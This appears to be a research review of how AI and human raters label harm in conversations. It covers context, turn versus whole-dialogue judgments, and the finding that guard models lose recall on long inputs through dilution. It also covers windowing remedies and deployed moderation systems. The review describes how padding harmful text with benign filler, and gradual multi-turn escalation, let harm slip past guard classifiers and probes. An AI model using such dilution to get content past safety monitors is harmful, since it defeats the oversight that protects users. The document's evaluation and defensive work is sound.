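Some newer models agree closely with people about whole dialogues. People and three models judged 390 dialogues for *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions. Kappa with the human labels was 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety judgments on 269 of 300 conversations with images. The reviewers rechecked the disagreements, which may have raised that figure if they settled some in the model's favor.

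Agreement was lower in *AICompanionBench* (2026), where the combined answer of 20 models had a kappa of 0.59 with the first human labels on 2,123 companion conversations. The task was harder because the labelers had to choose among nine categories, while people in CompanionSafe gave a yes or no about one named risk per dialogue.

Models sometimes flag less than people do. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a Ministral model to label about 125,000 conversations among software developers. Two people reviewed 1,874 of them, selected by a second program, and changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also recorded far fewer safety problems than human raters, although those problems concerned an agent's actions rather than harmful language. The models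 and tasks differ too much to show whether a larger unit makes models more lenient.

Researchers also give model judges different amounts of dialogue. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), the judge reads the conversation up to each turn and labels that turn, and a conversation is labeled unsafe if any turn is. The judge in *Jagged Judges* (2026) reads the full conversation but labels only the last response. Its instructions include a warning that a response may seem benign alone but be harmful in context. They include no warning about responses that seem harmful alone but are benign in context, which may make the judge more likely to answer "unsafe".

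To measure how context affects a judge, researchers would need to give it the same response with none, some and all of the dialogue, and have people label it under the same conditions. Yue and Vance's experiment comes close to this for a single earlier comment, but comparable tests with long dialogues are scarce. In their mental health audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues scored both turns and whole conversations, but used a different model for each. *SEA-SafeguardBench* varied the context only by including or leaving out the prompt.

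Models can label harm more accurately when they are given explanations of unfamiliar terms. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLM judges on 194 prompts with slang or events from after July 2024. Notes explaining the new terms raised the average F1 by 0.06, and irrelevant notes made no notable difference. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), notes on Korean culture raised the average score for recognizing hate speech from 0.22 to 0.61 for three non-Korean people and from 0.67 to 0.92 for GPT-4o. But the test had only 12 comments, and the people had already judged them once without the notes.

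With an earlier message, unlike a note, the labeler has to infer how the context changes the meaning of the reply. For "Keep the hell out", it also has to reject an obvious first reading. Alloula and colleagues found that judges rarely changed their labels when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had learned in training. This may be one reason Haiku kept flagging "you" after being told that direct address is not toxic.

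### Datasets whose in-context labels come from models

Dataset builders can't assume that a model shown the conversation will give the same labels as people who read it. A classifier trained on Haiku's in-context labels would probably learn to flag direct address and to treat rude replies to civil comments as worse than rude replies to rude ones. If the test labels also came from Haiku, the classifier would score well for repeating these errors.

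Adjusting for a model's overall error rates doesn't help if its errors depend on a comment's place in the conversation. The standard correction divides the measured trend by the difference between the share of toxic comments the model flags and the share of harmless comments it flags. For Haiku, this changes a rise of 0.93 points per level to 0.93 / (0.651 − 0.188), or about 2.0, which is even further from the slight fall in the crowd's labels.

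A better check would use human raters who see the same context as the model. Researchers would report errors separately for replies at different depths, with toxic and civil parents, and with and without "you". The raters would also have to label some parents together with their replies, so that researchers could calculate the reply risk ratio from human labels.

Threadsafe, a method by Yue and Vance, makes better use of a limited number of human labels. A statistical model uses the language model's scores to predict how people would label every comment. People then label a sample, chosen so that comments that strongly affect the trend and are hard to predict are more likely to be included. If a comment had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, its prediction error counts 20 times, to account for similar comments that nobody labeled. On the news comments, 1,000 human labels were typically enough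 to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but 250 were not.

Threadsafe corrects statistics about a corpus, such as the trend with depth, but doesn't fix wrong labels on individual comments, so it can't repair a training set. The corrected statistics also depend on whether the human raters saw the parent comment, so a dataset builder who uses a model still has to decide how much context to show the raters.

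## Tests of harm detection in long inputs

Yue and Vance had models label short comments, but guard models also have to check documents, long chats and responses of several thousand words. To test whether a classifier still detects harm in such inputs, researchers put a passage with a known label into harmless text and vary the text's length and the passage's position. They count how often the classifier gives the whole input the passage's label. The raters who labeled the passage saw only the passage, so researchers have to assume that the surrounding text doesn't change the correct label.

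### How recall falls with length

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models on harmful and harmless prompts and responses from 17 safety benchmarks, surrounded by Wikipedia text to make inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. At each length, the guards judged 2,200 inputs with a harmful passage and 1,600 with a harmless one. Two of the models have both a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 sets of results. For some of the guards, the table shows the share of harmful inputs each one caught.

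| Guard model | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 16,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 89% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 25% | 9% | 7% | 7% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 0% |
| Mean of all 15 results | 73% | 61% | 44% | 31% | 23% |

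Average recall on harmful inputs fell by 50 points, while recall on safe inputs hardly changed. The paper reports that recall on safe inputs fell by 1.3 points on average, but the numbers in its table average to a rise of 1.3, with 11 of the 15 results improving. Most guards therefore became more likely to label both harmful and safe inputs "safe" as the text got longer.

A few guards also stopped giving usable answers. At 32,000 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs didn't follow the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong. Part of WildGuard's drop to zero therefore comes from unusable outputs rather than from labeling the input safe.

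### Dilution and length

A harmful passage of 50 words makes up 20% of a 250-word input but only 0.16% of a 32,000-word one. Adding harmless text therefore lengthens the input and also shrinks the harmful share, an effect called dilution. To separate length from dilution, Chen and colleagues made a second set of inputs by repeating the harmful passage until it filled the whole text. These inputs were just as long but had no dilution.

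With harmless filler, average recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. (These averages cover the 13 models once each, using the strict setting where there was a choice.) With the repeated passage, it fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. The gap between the two kinds of input grew from 9.4 to 42.4 points, so the total fall divides into two parts:

$$\underbrace{76.0 - 25.1}_{50.9\ \text{total}} = \underbrace{85.4 - 67.5}_{17.9\ \text{length}} + \underbrace{42.4 - 9.4}_{33.0\ \text{dilution}}$$

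By this estimate, dilution caused about two-thirds of the loss. The true share may be lower, because repeating a passage gives a guard many chances to detect the same harm. A fairer comparison would use a long text that is harmful throughout but not repetitive.

*Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) used prompts that were long to begin with. The detector, kNNGuard, compares a language model's internal state after reading a prompt with its states for 100 labeled examples. The part of kNNGuard that uses these states had a ROC AUC of 0.74 on prompts of up to 256 tokens (the words and word pieces that a model processes) but only 0.55 on prompts of more than 1,000. The harm was not confined to one spot, since chunks from the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts were about equally good at revealing it. Replacing the short labeled examples with long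 ones raised the score from 0.55 to 0.72, so much of the loss came from comparing long prompts with short ones. That cause is specific to this kind of detector, but the result shows that length can make detection much worse even when harm runs through the whole text.

Adding harmless text to a request can also change a guard model's judgment. Many AI systems search for documents related to a user's request and add them to it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia documents. On average, the documents changed the guards' judgments of 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong.

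For most of the guards, the first document caused nearly all the changes in judgment. Dilution alone can't easily explain this. If a request has 15 words and each document has 165, the first document reduces the request's share of the text from 100% to about 8%, a twelvefold drop, and nine more reduce it to 0.9%, another ninefold drop. If only the share mattered, the later documents should also have changed many judgments. She et al. suggest that guards may associate encyclopedic text with safe content. On harmless requests, most of the changes corrected false alarms, which fits that explanation and matches the drift toward "safe" in the LongGuard results.

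### Attention to the harmful passage

To explain the effect of dilution, Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the guards. Attention is the weight a language model gives each earlier token when it processes a new one. The weights add up to 1, so harmless text takes some of the total. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the attention on the harmful passage when the guard gave its verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The passage's share of the text fell 128-fold, so the guards were still picking it out, though less strongly.

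Each guard gives a score $\ell$ to the answers "unsafe" and "safe" and chooses the higher one, so its verdict depends on the margin:

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

The margin shrank as attention to the passage fell, and in several guards it often became negative. Across the 48 combinations of guard and length, attention and margin correlated at 0.65 after controlling for length. This is weak evidence of causation, because differences between the six guards could produce the same correlation.

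Chen and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed what the guards could see. On inputs of 8,000 words or more, the six guards had an average recall of 47.8%. When the researchers hid the filler, leaving only the harmful passage, recall rose to 70.2%. When they showed an equal amount of filler instead, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the inputs, although they could see nothing harmful. Some of the apparent detections in these tests are therefore probably false alarms on inputs that happen to contain a harmful passage.

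In another intervention, the team multiplied the attention on the passage by eight in the 5% of attention heads that best picked it out. (A head is a part of the network that calculates its own attention weights.) Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not improve it. Since hiding the filler raised recall by 22 points, weak attention in these heads seems to explain only part of the loss.

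That intervention requires knowing where the harmful passage is, so for practical use Chen and colleagues sharpened the weights in the same heads, which shifts weight from low-weight tokens to high-weight ones. At one of the settings they tested, a token with twice the weight of another gets four times its weight. With settings adjusted to the length of the input, sharpening raised the average F1 on harmful inputs from 64.9 to 76.4, but it also raised the share of safe inputs flagged from 16.9% to 21.9%.

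### Position, prevalence and explicitness

The guards in the LongGuard tests found harmful prompts more easily at the very start or end of an input than in between. The difference was 7 points at 250 words and 31 points at 16,000. They found harmful responses most easily at the start, whatever the input's length. At 32,000 words, recall for prompts at the very end dropped sharply, perhaps because the inputs were longer than some guards can handle.

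*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) used a smaller unit of judgment, the sentence. It gave numbered lists of sentences, mostly from social media, to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked for the numbers of the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. Most lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. The models had to find each harmful sentence, whereas a guard in LongGuard could succeed by noticing any harm in the input.

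The models also did worse when Ghorbanpour and Fraser added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. Both recall and precision fell. Precision would have fallen even if the models had caught just as many harmful sentences, because each added harmless sentence is another chance for a false alarm. The fall in recall is better evidence that the models overlooked harmful sentences in longer lists.

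The models had the best balance of scores when about a quarter of the text was harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that models have a built-in expectation of how common harm is, but fixed error rates could produce the same pattern. If a model always found 70% of harmful sentences and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, its macro F1 would be 0.66 when 5% of the sentences were harmful and 0.80 at both 25% and 50%. However, the models' recall rose with prevalence, which fixed error rates can't explain.

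Long lists did reduce over-flagging. When Llama 3 judged sentences one at a time, it found 98% of the toxic ones but flagged 37% of all sentences in a dataset where only 11% were toxic. When it judged sentences in lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, though it missed more of the toxic ones. Seeing many sentences together apparently made the model less likely to call any one of them toxic.

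Models generally found harmful sentences most easily near the start of a list and least easily near the end. In LongGuard, however, the end was often a good position for detecting harm in prompts. The tasks differ too much to say why. Explicit harm was easier to find than implied harm, but this was also true when sentences were shown alone. Qwen 2.5, for example, found 87% of explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of implicitly offensive ones in that setting.

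### Detectors that cope with long inputs

A guard model can perform well on long text. In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model of the same name on examples of up to 32,000 tokens. They tested it on 282 items of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, including incident reports and long conversations. They inserted harmful content at various depths in the unsafe items. AprielGuard found 96% of the safety violations and flagged 1% of the safe items.

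AprielGuard found 78% of the violations when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, compared with 96% when it didn't. The paper still calls the 78% result strong performance. It doesn't break the results down by length, and no other guard took the same test, so the results can't show how much the long training examples helped.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for requests to help with cyberattacks. It tested probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal states while the model processes a prompt. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and conversations. The long test prompts combined harmful requests with computer code and ran to about a million tokens at most. The table also includes Gemini models that classified the prompts directly.

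| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
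| Attention probe using only its highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |

An attention probe averages evidence over the whole prompt, giving some tokens more weight. Training it on long prompts cut its miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Using the highest-scoring window instead of the average worked almost as well without any long training examples. The last probe in the table caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

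The multi-turn attacks are conversations that begin innocently and gradually become malicious. Most of the detectors missed far more of these than of the short attacks, even though the probes' training data included such conversations. The probe with 10-token windows missed 26.3%, nearly nine times its rate for the long attacks, which contain a harmful request within a million tokens of code.

*LongSafety* (2025) tests whether language models respond safely to long inputs. Its 1,543 cases average 5,424 words, and most of the 16 models tested gave safe responses less than 55% of the time. A model can recognize the harm in an input and still respond unsafely, so these scores can't be compared with detection rates.

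### When the surrounding text matters

In all the tests that insert a passage, the passage is harmful or harmless by itself. Chen and colleagues chose filler meant to be neutral, which a correct guard would ignore. A classifier that judged every sentence correctly by itself could get a perfect score on these tests, but it would still flag "Keep the hell out" in a conversation about a movie title.

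In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia text with real conversations. Average recall again fell, from 69% at 250 words to 27% at 32,000. But the conversations were unrelated to the passages inserted into them, and nobody judged whether the conversations changed the passages' meaning.

A better test would use long versions of the paired dialogues in *Calling the Bluff*, which end with the same message but have opposite labels. Researchers could vary the distance between the final message and the earlier remark that determines its meaning, and have raters label the message after reading the whole conversation.

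### Splitting text into windows

The usual remedy for dilution is to split a long input into short windows, judge each one separately and flag the input if any window is harmful. A 50-word passage makes up a fifth of any 250-word window that contains all of it, however long the full text is. Chen and colleagues used windows of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. At 32,000 words, splitting raised the average F1 on harmful inputs from about 40 to 79. The gain was small for guards that were already good at long inputs, such as PolyGuard.

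Using windows also causes more false alarms, as the any-turn rule does for conversations. The next table shows the share of safe inputs that the six guards flagged, on average, with fixed-size windows.

| Input length | 64-word windows | 128-word windows | 256-word windows | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | 22% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| 4,000 words | 44% | 35% | 28% | 22% |
| 32,000 words | 75% | 58% | 45% | 35% |

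Ordinary text would probably cause even more false alarms. Before the test, Chen and colleagues ran the Wikipedia passages through several guard models and removed any that at least one model flagged. The remaining filler was therefore less likely than ordinary text to trigger a guard, but the guards still flagged between 35% and 75% of the longest safe inputs.

Kasundra and colleagues compared AprielGuard with other models, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they had to split longer inputs into windows for it. In records of AI agents carrying out tasks, some of them up to 32,000 tokens long, Prompt Guard 2 caught 75% of the attempts to manipulate the agent but also flagged 71% of the records without one. On public tests made up mostly of single prompts, it caught 77% and wrongly flagged only 17%. The agent records differ from those prompts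 in more than length, so splitting may not be the only reason for the false alarms.

Overlapping windows prevent a boundary from cutting a short harmful passage in two. In one of Ronchetti's setups, windows of about 256 tokens overlap by 64, so any passage of up to 64 tokens is complete in at least one window. But overlap can't connect a message to something a person wrote thousands of words earlier, such as the meaning of a code word or the fact that the conversation is a story.

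Windows can still preserve some context. In Xu and colleagues' chatbot conversations, a single earlier message provided most of the benefit of context, and a window of a few hundred words will often include that message. To make sure it does, a developer could start new windows only between messages and repeat the last message or two from the previous window.

The rule for combining the windows is a harder problem. If one flagged window is enough to flag the whole input, a harmless explanation in another window can't cancel the flag. On Twitter, when reading the thread changed raters' labels, the change was usually from abusive to harmless. This rule can make that correction only if the message and the explanation are in the same window. Even then, an overlapping window that includes the message but not the explanation might still be flagged. The rule also misses harm that emerges only over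 many turns.

Some detectors score a language model's internal states at many points in a single pass over the whole, uncut input. Each state can reflect all the text up to that point. The windows in Kramár and colleagues' probes work this way. Ronchetti scored the states at every 256th token, which raised ROC AUC on long harmful prompts from 0.72 to 0.83.

However, an intermediate state can't reflect text that comes after it. Ronchetti also tested the detector on whether an answer at the end of an input agreed with a long passage before it. On this task, scoring the intermediate states lowered ROC AUC from 0.61 to 0.56, since nearly all of them came before the answer. Harm detection has the same difficulty when a later message reveals what an earlier one meant.

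A service could also use windows only to decide which inputs to read in full. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the full prompt whenever the probe was uncertain, which happened for 8% of inputs. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. The second reading can clear a message that looked harmful only in its window, but it can't catch harm in a conversation that the first detector confidently passed as safe.

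## Units of judgment in deployed moderation

Most moderation services used by websites and AI companies label one message at a time. Some also read earlier messages for context, but the unit of judgment is still the single message.

### What the products judge

Perspective, the toxicity scorer in many of the earlier experiments, labels single comments. More than 1,000 partners have used it, almost two billion times a day, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. Google's 2020 version of the interface includes context fields for an article, a parent comment and earlier messages. But the models ignored these fields, and context was listed as "coming soon", according to ModsysML's *Google*, a page of notes copied from Google's documentation.

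When Xenos and colleagues joined a parent comment and its reply into one text, Perspective's score described both messages together. Perspective could also score each sentence of a long comment to help moderators find the toxic part, but it offered no unit larger than the comment.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and reduced demand for a standalone tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for research measurement tools. Yue and Vance point out that much of what researchers believe about toxic conversations, including that longer ones are more toxic, comes from automatic labelers, usually Perspective. If a replacement that reads context gives different results on new comments, nobody will be able to run Perspective on those comments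 to find out why.

OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, a service that scores text or an image in 13 categories of harm. It judges whatever the developer sends as one item. Developers can also request moderation when they generate a response with a model, and they then get separate scores for the input and the output. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises against automatically blocking text based on the scores. Raters who judged the question and answer as a pair, as in BeaverTails, would call most such refusals safe.

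Llama Guard 4 takes a conversation as input but labels only one message. Its standard prompt, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, specifies an assessment of "ONLY THE LAST" message from either the user or the AI system. Developers must leave out the system's answer when checking a user's message, and must include the user's message as context when checking the answer.

In its prompt for the first Llama Guard, Meta asked about the user or the AI system "in the above conversation", which seems to cover all of that speaker's messages. Meta's prompt for Llama Guard 2 restricts the assessment to the last message. This restriction suits a filter that runs after every message, because otherwise one unsafe message early in a chat would cause a flag at every later check. But it may also help explain why Llama Guard 4 found so few of the harmful user sides in Huang and colleagues' dialogues,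 where the correct label covered everything the user had written. If the team used Meta's standard prompt, the model classified only the last message.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier that judges a model's output together with the conversation that led to it, because earlier classifiers had missed harm by examining outputs in isolation. A first check that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. The full system uses about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier version that applied an exchange classifier to everything, and it refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

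Smaller vendors also advertise that their systems use context. Moderation API's *Perspective API alternative* lists awareness of several messages among the features that Perspective never had. This is marketing, and a system that uses earlier messages doesn't necessarily label the whole conversation.

| System | Text it reads | Text the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | One comment | The comment, or each sentence in it |
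| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Whatever the developer sends | The same text |
| First Llama Guard | The conversation | Apparently all messages from one speaker |
| Llama Guard 4 | The conversation | The last message from one speaker |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | The output and the conversation before it | The output in its context |

### Toxicity rates in shared chats

The choice between messages and conversations also affects how common harm appears to be. In *SHARECHAT*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that people had made public through sharing links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. They classified the messages with Detoxify, counting scores above 0.1 as toxic, and with OpenAI's moderation service. They report both the share of messages flagged and the share of conversations containing toxic content.

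| Messages | Classifier | Messages flagged | Conversations with a flagged message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | Detoxify | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| Users' messages | OpenAI | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| Chatbots' answers | Detoxify | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Chatbots' answers | OpenAI | 3.2% | 5.8% |

OpenAI's classifier flags slightly more chatbot answers than user messages, but more conversations contain a flagged user message than a flagged answer. This can happen because the flagged answers are concentrated in fewer conversations. The conversations average 4.62 exchanges of one user message and one answer, so a conversation with any flagged answers has about 2.5 of them, while one with any flagged user messages has about 2.0.

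An invented example shows how far apart the rates can be. Suppose 90 conversations have two user messages each and ten have 32 each, for a total of 500, and a classifier flags 20 of the messages.

| Location of the 20 flagged messages | Share of all messages | Average share per conversation | Conversations with a flagged message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 20 short conversations | 4% | 10% | 20% |
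| All in one long conversation | 4% | 0.6% | 1% |

The first rate weights every message equally, so long conversations dominate it, while the second weights every conversation equally. The third follows the any-turn rule, so it depends on how flagged messages are spread across conversations and tends to rise with conversation length.

Averaging the scores before applying a threshold would give yet another rate, because low-scoring messages dilute high-scoring ones. If one message has a Detoxify score of 0.9 and nine others score 0.01, the average is 0.099, just below the threshold of 0.1, so the conversation would count as harmless.

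Differences in conversation length also distort comparisons between platforms. OpenAI's classifier labeled 2.8% of users' messages to ChatGPT as toxic, about twice the 1.3% for Perplexity. But 7.5% of ChatGPT conversations contained at least one such message, more than four times the 1.7% for Perplexity. Much of this larger gap probably comes from length, since ChatGPT conversations averaged 5.3 exchanges and Perplexity ones 1.4. ChatGPT's rate was higher at both levels, which Yan and colleagues take as a sign that the platforms differ because of their design and use. That may also be true.

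The unit can change which chatbot looks worst. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's answers and 3.7% of Grok's, but a smaller share of Claude's conversations contained a flagged answer (4.8%, compared with 5.2% for Grok). Claude's flagged answers must have been concentrated in a few long chats. The dataset has only 946 Claude conversations, so a few users could have produced this result.

Yan and colleagues also conclude that their dataset, ShareChat, is less toxic than earlier collections. They compare the 2.9% of its user messages flagged as toxic with 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations. But the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations average 2.02 exchanges, so they have about 0.062 flagged user messages each, and at most 6.2% of them can contain one. In ShareChat, 6.8% of conversations contain a flagged user message. If both figures cover comparable parts of the datasets,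 ShareChat has the lower rate per message and the higher rate per conversation.

The conversation rates come from flags on separate messages, so none of these figures measures harm in a conversation as a whole. Nobody checked the flags against human judgments. People also choose which chats to share, so the rates don't describe chatbot use in general.

Yan and colleagues also correlated the average toxicity of a user's messages with that of the chatbot's answers in the same conversation, and found rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 on the five platforms. They conclude that toxic users elicit toxic answers. But averages discard the order of the messages, so they can't show whether the user or the chatbot was toxic first. A crime story or a request to translate an insult would also raise both scores. Comparing each answer with the message just before it would be a better test.

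### Posts that reviewers removed despite their context

Records of moderation mistakes can show that ignoring context causes harm, but they rarely compare two units of judgment on the same cases. The best records come from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

In its *Wampum belt* decision (2021), the Board considered a post in which an Indigenous artist in North America shared a picture of a beaded belt titled "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", a reference to the forced assimilation of Indigenous children. Meta's automated systems flagged the post, a reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta restored the post only after the Board selected the case. The Board found the post to be a clear example of counter-speech.

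*Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerned an Instagram post with pictures of Arabic slurs for effeminate men. The writer explained in the caption that they didn't condone the words and wanted to reclaim them. Meta removed the post, restored it on appeal, removed it again after another report and then restored it again. The Board ruled that Meta had been wrong to remove it.

In both cases the post itself contained the explanation, so the reviewers' official unit was large enough. But they seem to have reacted to a word or phrase rather than to the whole post. A larger unit would not have fixed this, just as showing crowd workers a thread doesn't ensure that they read it.

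The *Nazi quote* decision (2021) gives a clearer reason to show reviewers more text. Facebook had removed a post containing a quotation misattributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. The user said they had meant to compare Donald Trump's presidency with the Nazi regime, and the Board noted that comments from the user's friends supported this. A reviewer who read only the post would not have seen those comments.

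Considering context doesn't always lead the Oversight Board to restore a post. In *South Africa slurs* (2021), the Board upheld the removal of a post about inequality because one of its words degraded the people it targeted in the South African setting. The Board also chooses a small number of difficult or important cases, so we can't use its decisions to estimate how often context would change Meta's decisions, or whether it would lead to more removals or fewer. To find out, Meta would have to give a random sample of posts to two groups of reviewers and show only one group the surrounding discussion.

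### Safeguards in long conversations

Chatbots create a different problem, because the company's own model writes half of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a person first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that violates the safeguards.

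This is a failure of the model's behavior, separate from classifiers' loss of recall on long inputs. A classifier that judged every answer alone might still catch the bad one. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers had let some content through, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was. OpenAI didn't say in the statement whether missing context was the reason.

OpenAI has since changed both the model and the amount of text it takes into account. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI says it began routing sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks in long sessions. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

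OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced new training to help ChatGPT notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation. OpenAI also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that a separate model writes in rare, high-risk situations. With these notes, ChatGPT can consider a warning sign from one chat when the same person starts another.

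In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The earlier result of 95% could have risen by only about a twentieth, so the new tests must have been harder or measured something else.

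The tests also don't isolate the effect of context, because OpenAI changed its policies and training at the same time. To measure that effect, the company could run the updated model on the same final request with and without the earlier messages, and have clinicians judge both answers.

### Why providers keep the unit small

The most practical reason to judge units smaller than a conversation is speed. A filter has to decide before a comment appears or a chatbot's answer reaches the user, and a label on a whole conversation comes too late for that. Even a label on a whole answer can come too late if the application displays the answer as the model writes it. OpenAI's moderation scores then arrive only after the answer is complete, so the user may already have read the harmful part.

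Cost rises quickly if a classifier rereads the whole conversation after every exchange. For $n$ exchanges of $T$ tokens each, it reads

$$T + 2T + \dots + nT = T\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total, compared with $nT$ if it reads each exchange once. In ShareChat, an average exchange has about 1,250 tokens. For a conversation of 50 such exchanges, the totals are about 1.6 million and 62,500 tokens. PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists a price of $0.18 per million tokens, at which the checks would cost about 29 cents with the full conversation and 1.1 cents without it. A service with a million such conversations a day would pay about $287,000 instead of $11,000.

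Most conversations are much shorter. At ShareChat's median of two exchanges, rereading adds only 50% more computation. A developer can also store the classifier's intermediate results instead of processing the same text again, or use probes on the chatbot's internal states, which the chatbot computes anyway. The extra computation is therefore a good reason to avoid rereading long chats from scratch, but a weak reason to leave out the parent of a short comment.

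According to ModsysML's notes, Google said it had Perspective's models work only on individual comments for privacy reasons. This is a valid concern for private messages, because sending the context means sending other people's words to an outside company. Google's service could also store the comments and context it received and use them for debugging, unless developers turned this off. Privacy is a weaker objection for replies on a public news site, where anyone can read the parent comment. It is a much stronger objection to linking separate conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI limits its safety summaries to serious concerns and keeps them only for a limited time.

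Human reviewers have little time for context. Before The New York Times adopted Perspective's technology, its moderators reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day, and the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. If reading the parent comment took 20 seconds, doing so for every comment would add about 61 hours of work a day. With Perspective's help, the newspaper later tripled the number of articles open to comments, so a tool that judged each comment alone was still useful for deciding what people should look at.

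### Fetching context only when it matters

Most of these costs fall if a service fetches context only for messages that seem to need it. In the example of 50 exchanges, rereading the conversation at a random 5% of the checks would bring the cost to about 2.6 cents, compared with 29 cents for rereading it every time. Xenos and colleagues' model for predicting which comments depend on context could help to choose those messages, as could Perspective's scores. ModsysML's notes suggest that a publisher with many moderators spend extra time on comments that score between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is unsure.

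Anthropic uses a first check to decide which exchanges get a closer look. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company can dismiss flagged cases or give them low priority, so reviewers don't examine every case in detail. A ban can extend beyond the conversation to all of a person's accounts.

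Fetching context on demand is better at correcting false alarms than at finding hidden harm. A profane joke will probably trigger the first check, and the rest of the thread can then show that it is harmless. But if a filter reads only the reply "Yes, you should definitely do it!", nothing in it would trigger a look at the preceding question about self-harm. Xenos and colleagues' model has the same bias, since they used it to find comments that would look less toxic in context.

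A service can reduce this problem by including a little context in every first check, such as the previous message, or by carrying forward a short record of earlier warning signs. OpenAI's safety summaries carry such a record across conversations. The model then doesn't have to reread old chats, but any mistake in a summary can affect how it treats the person later. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy.
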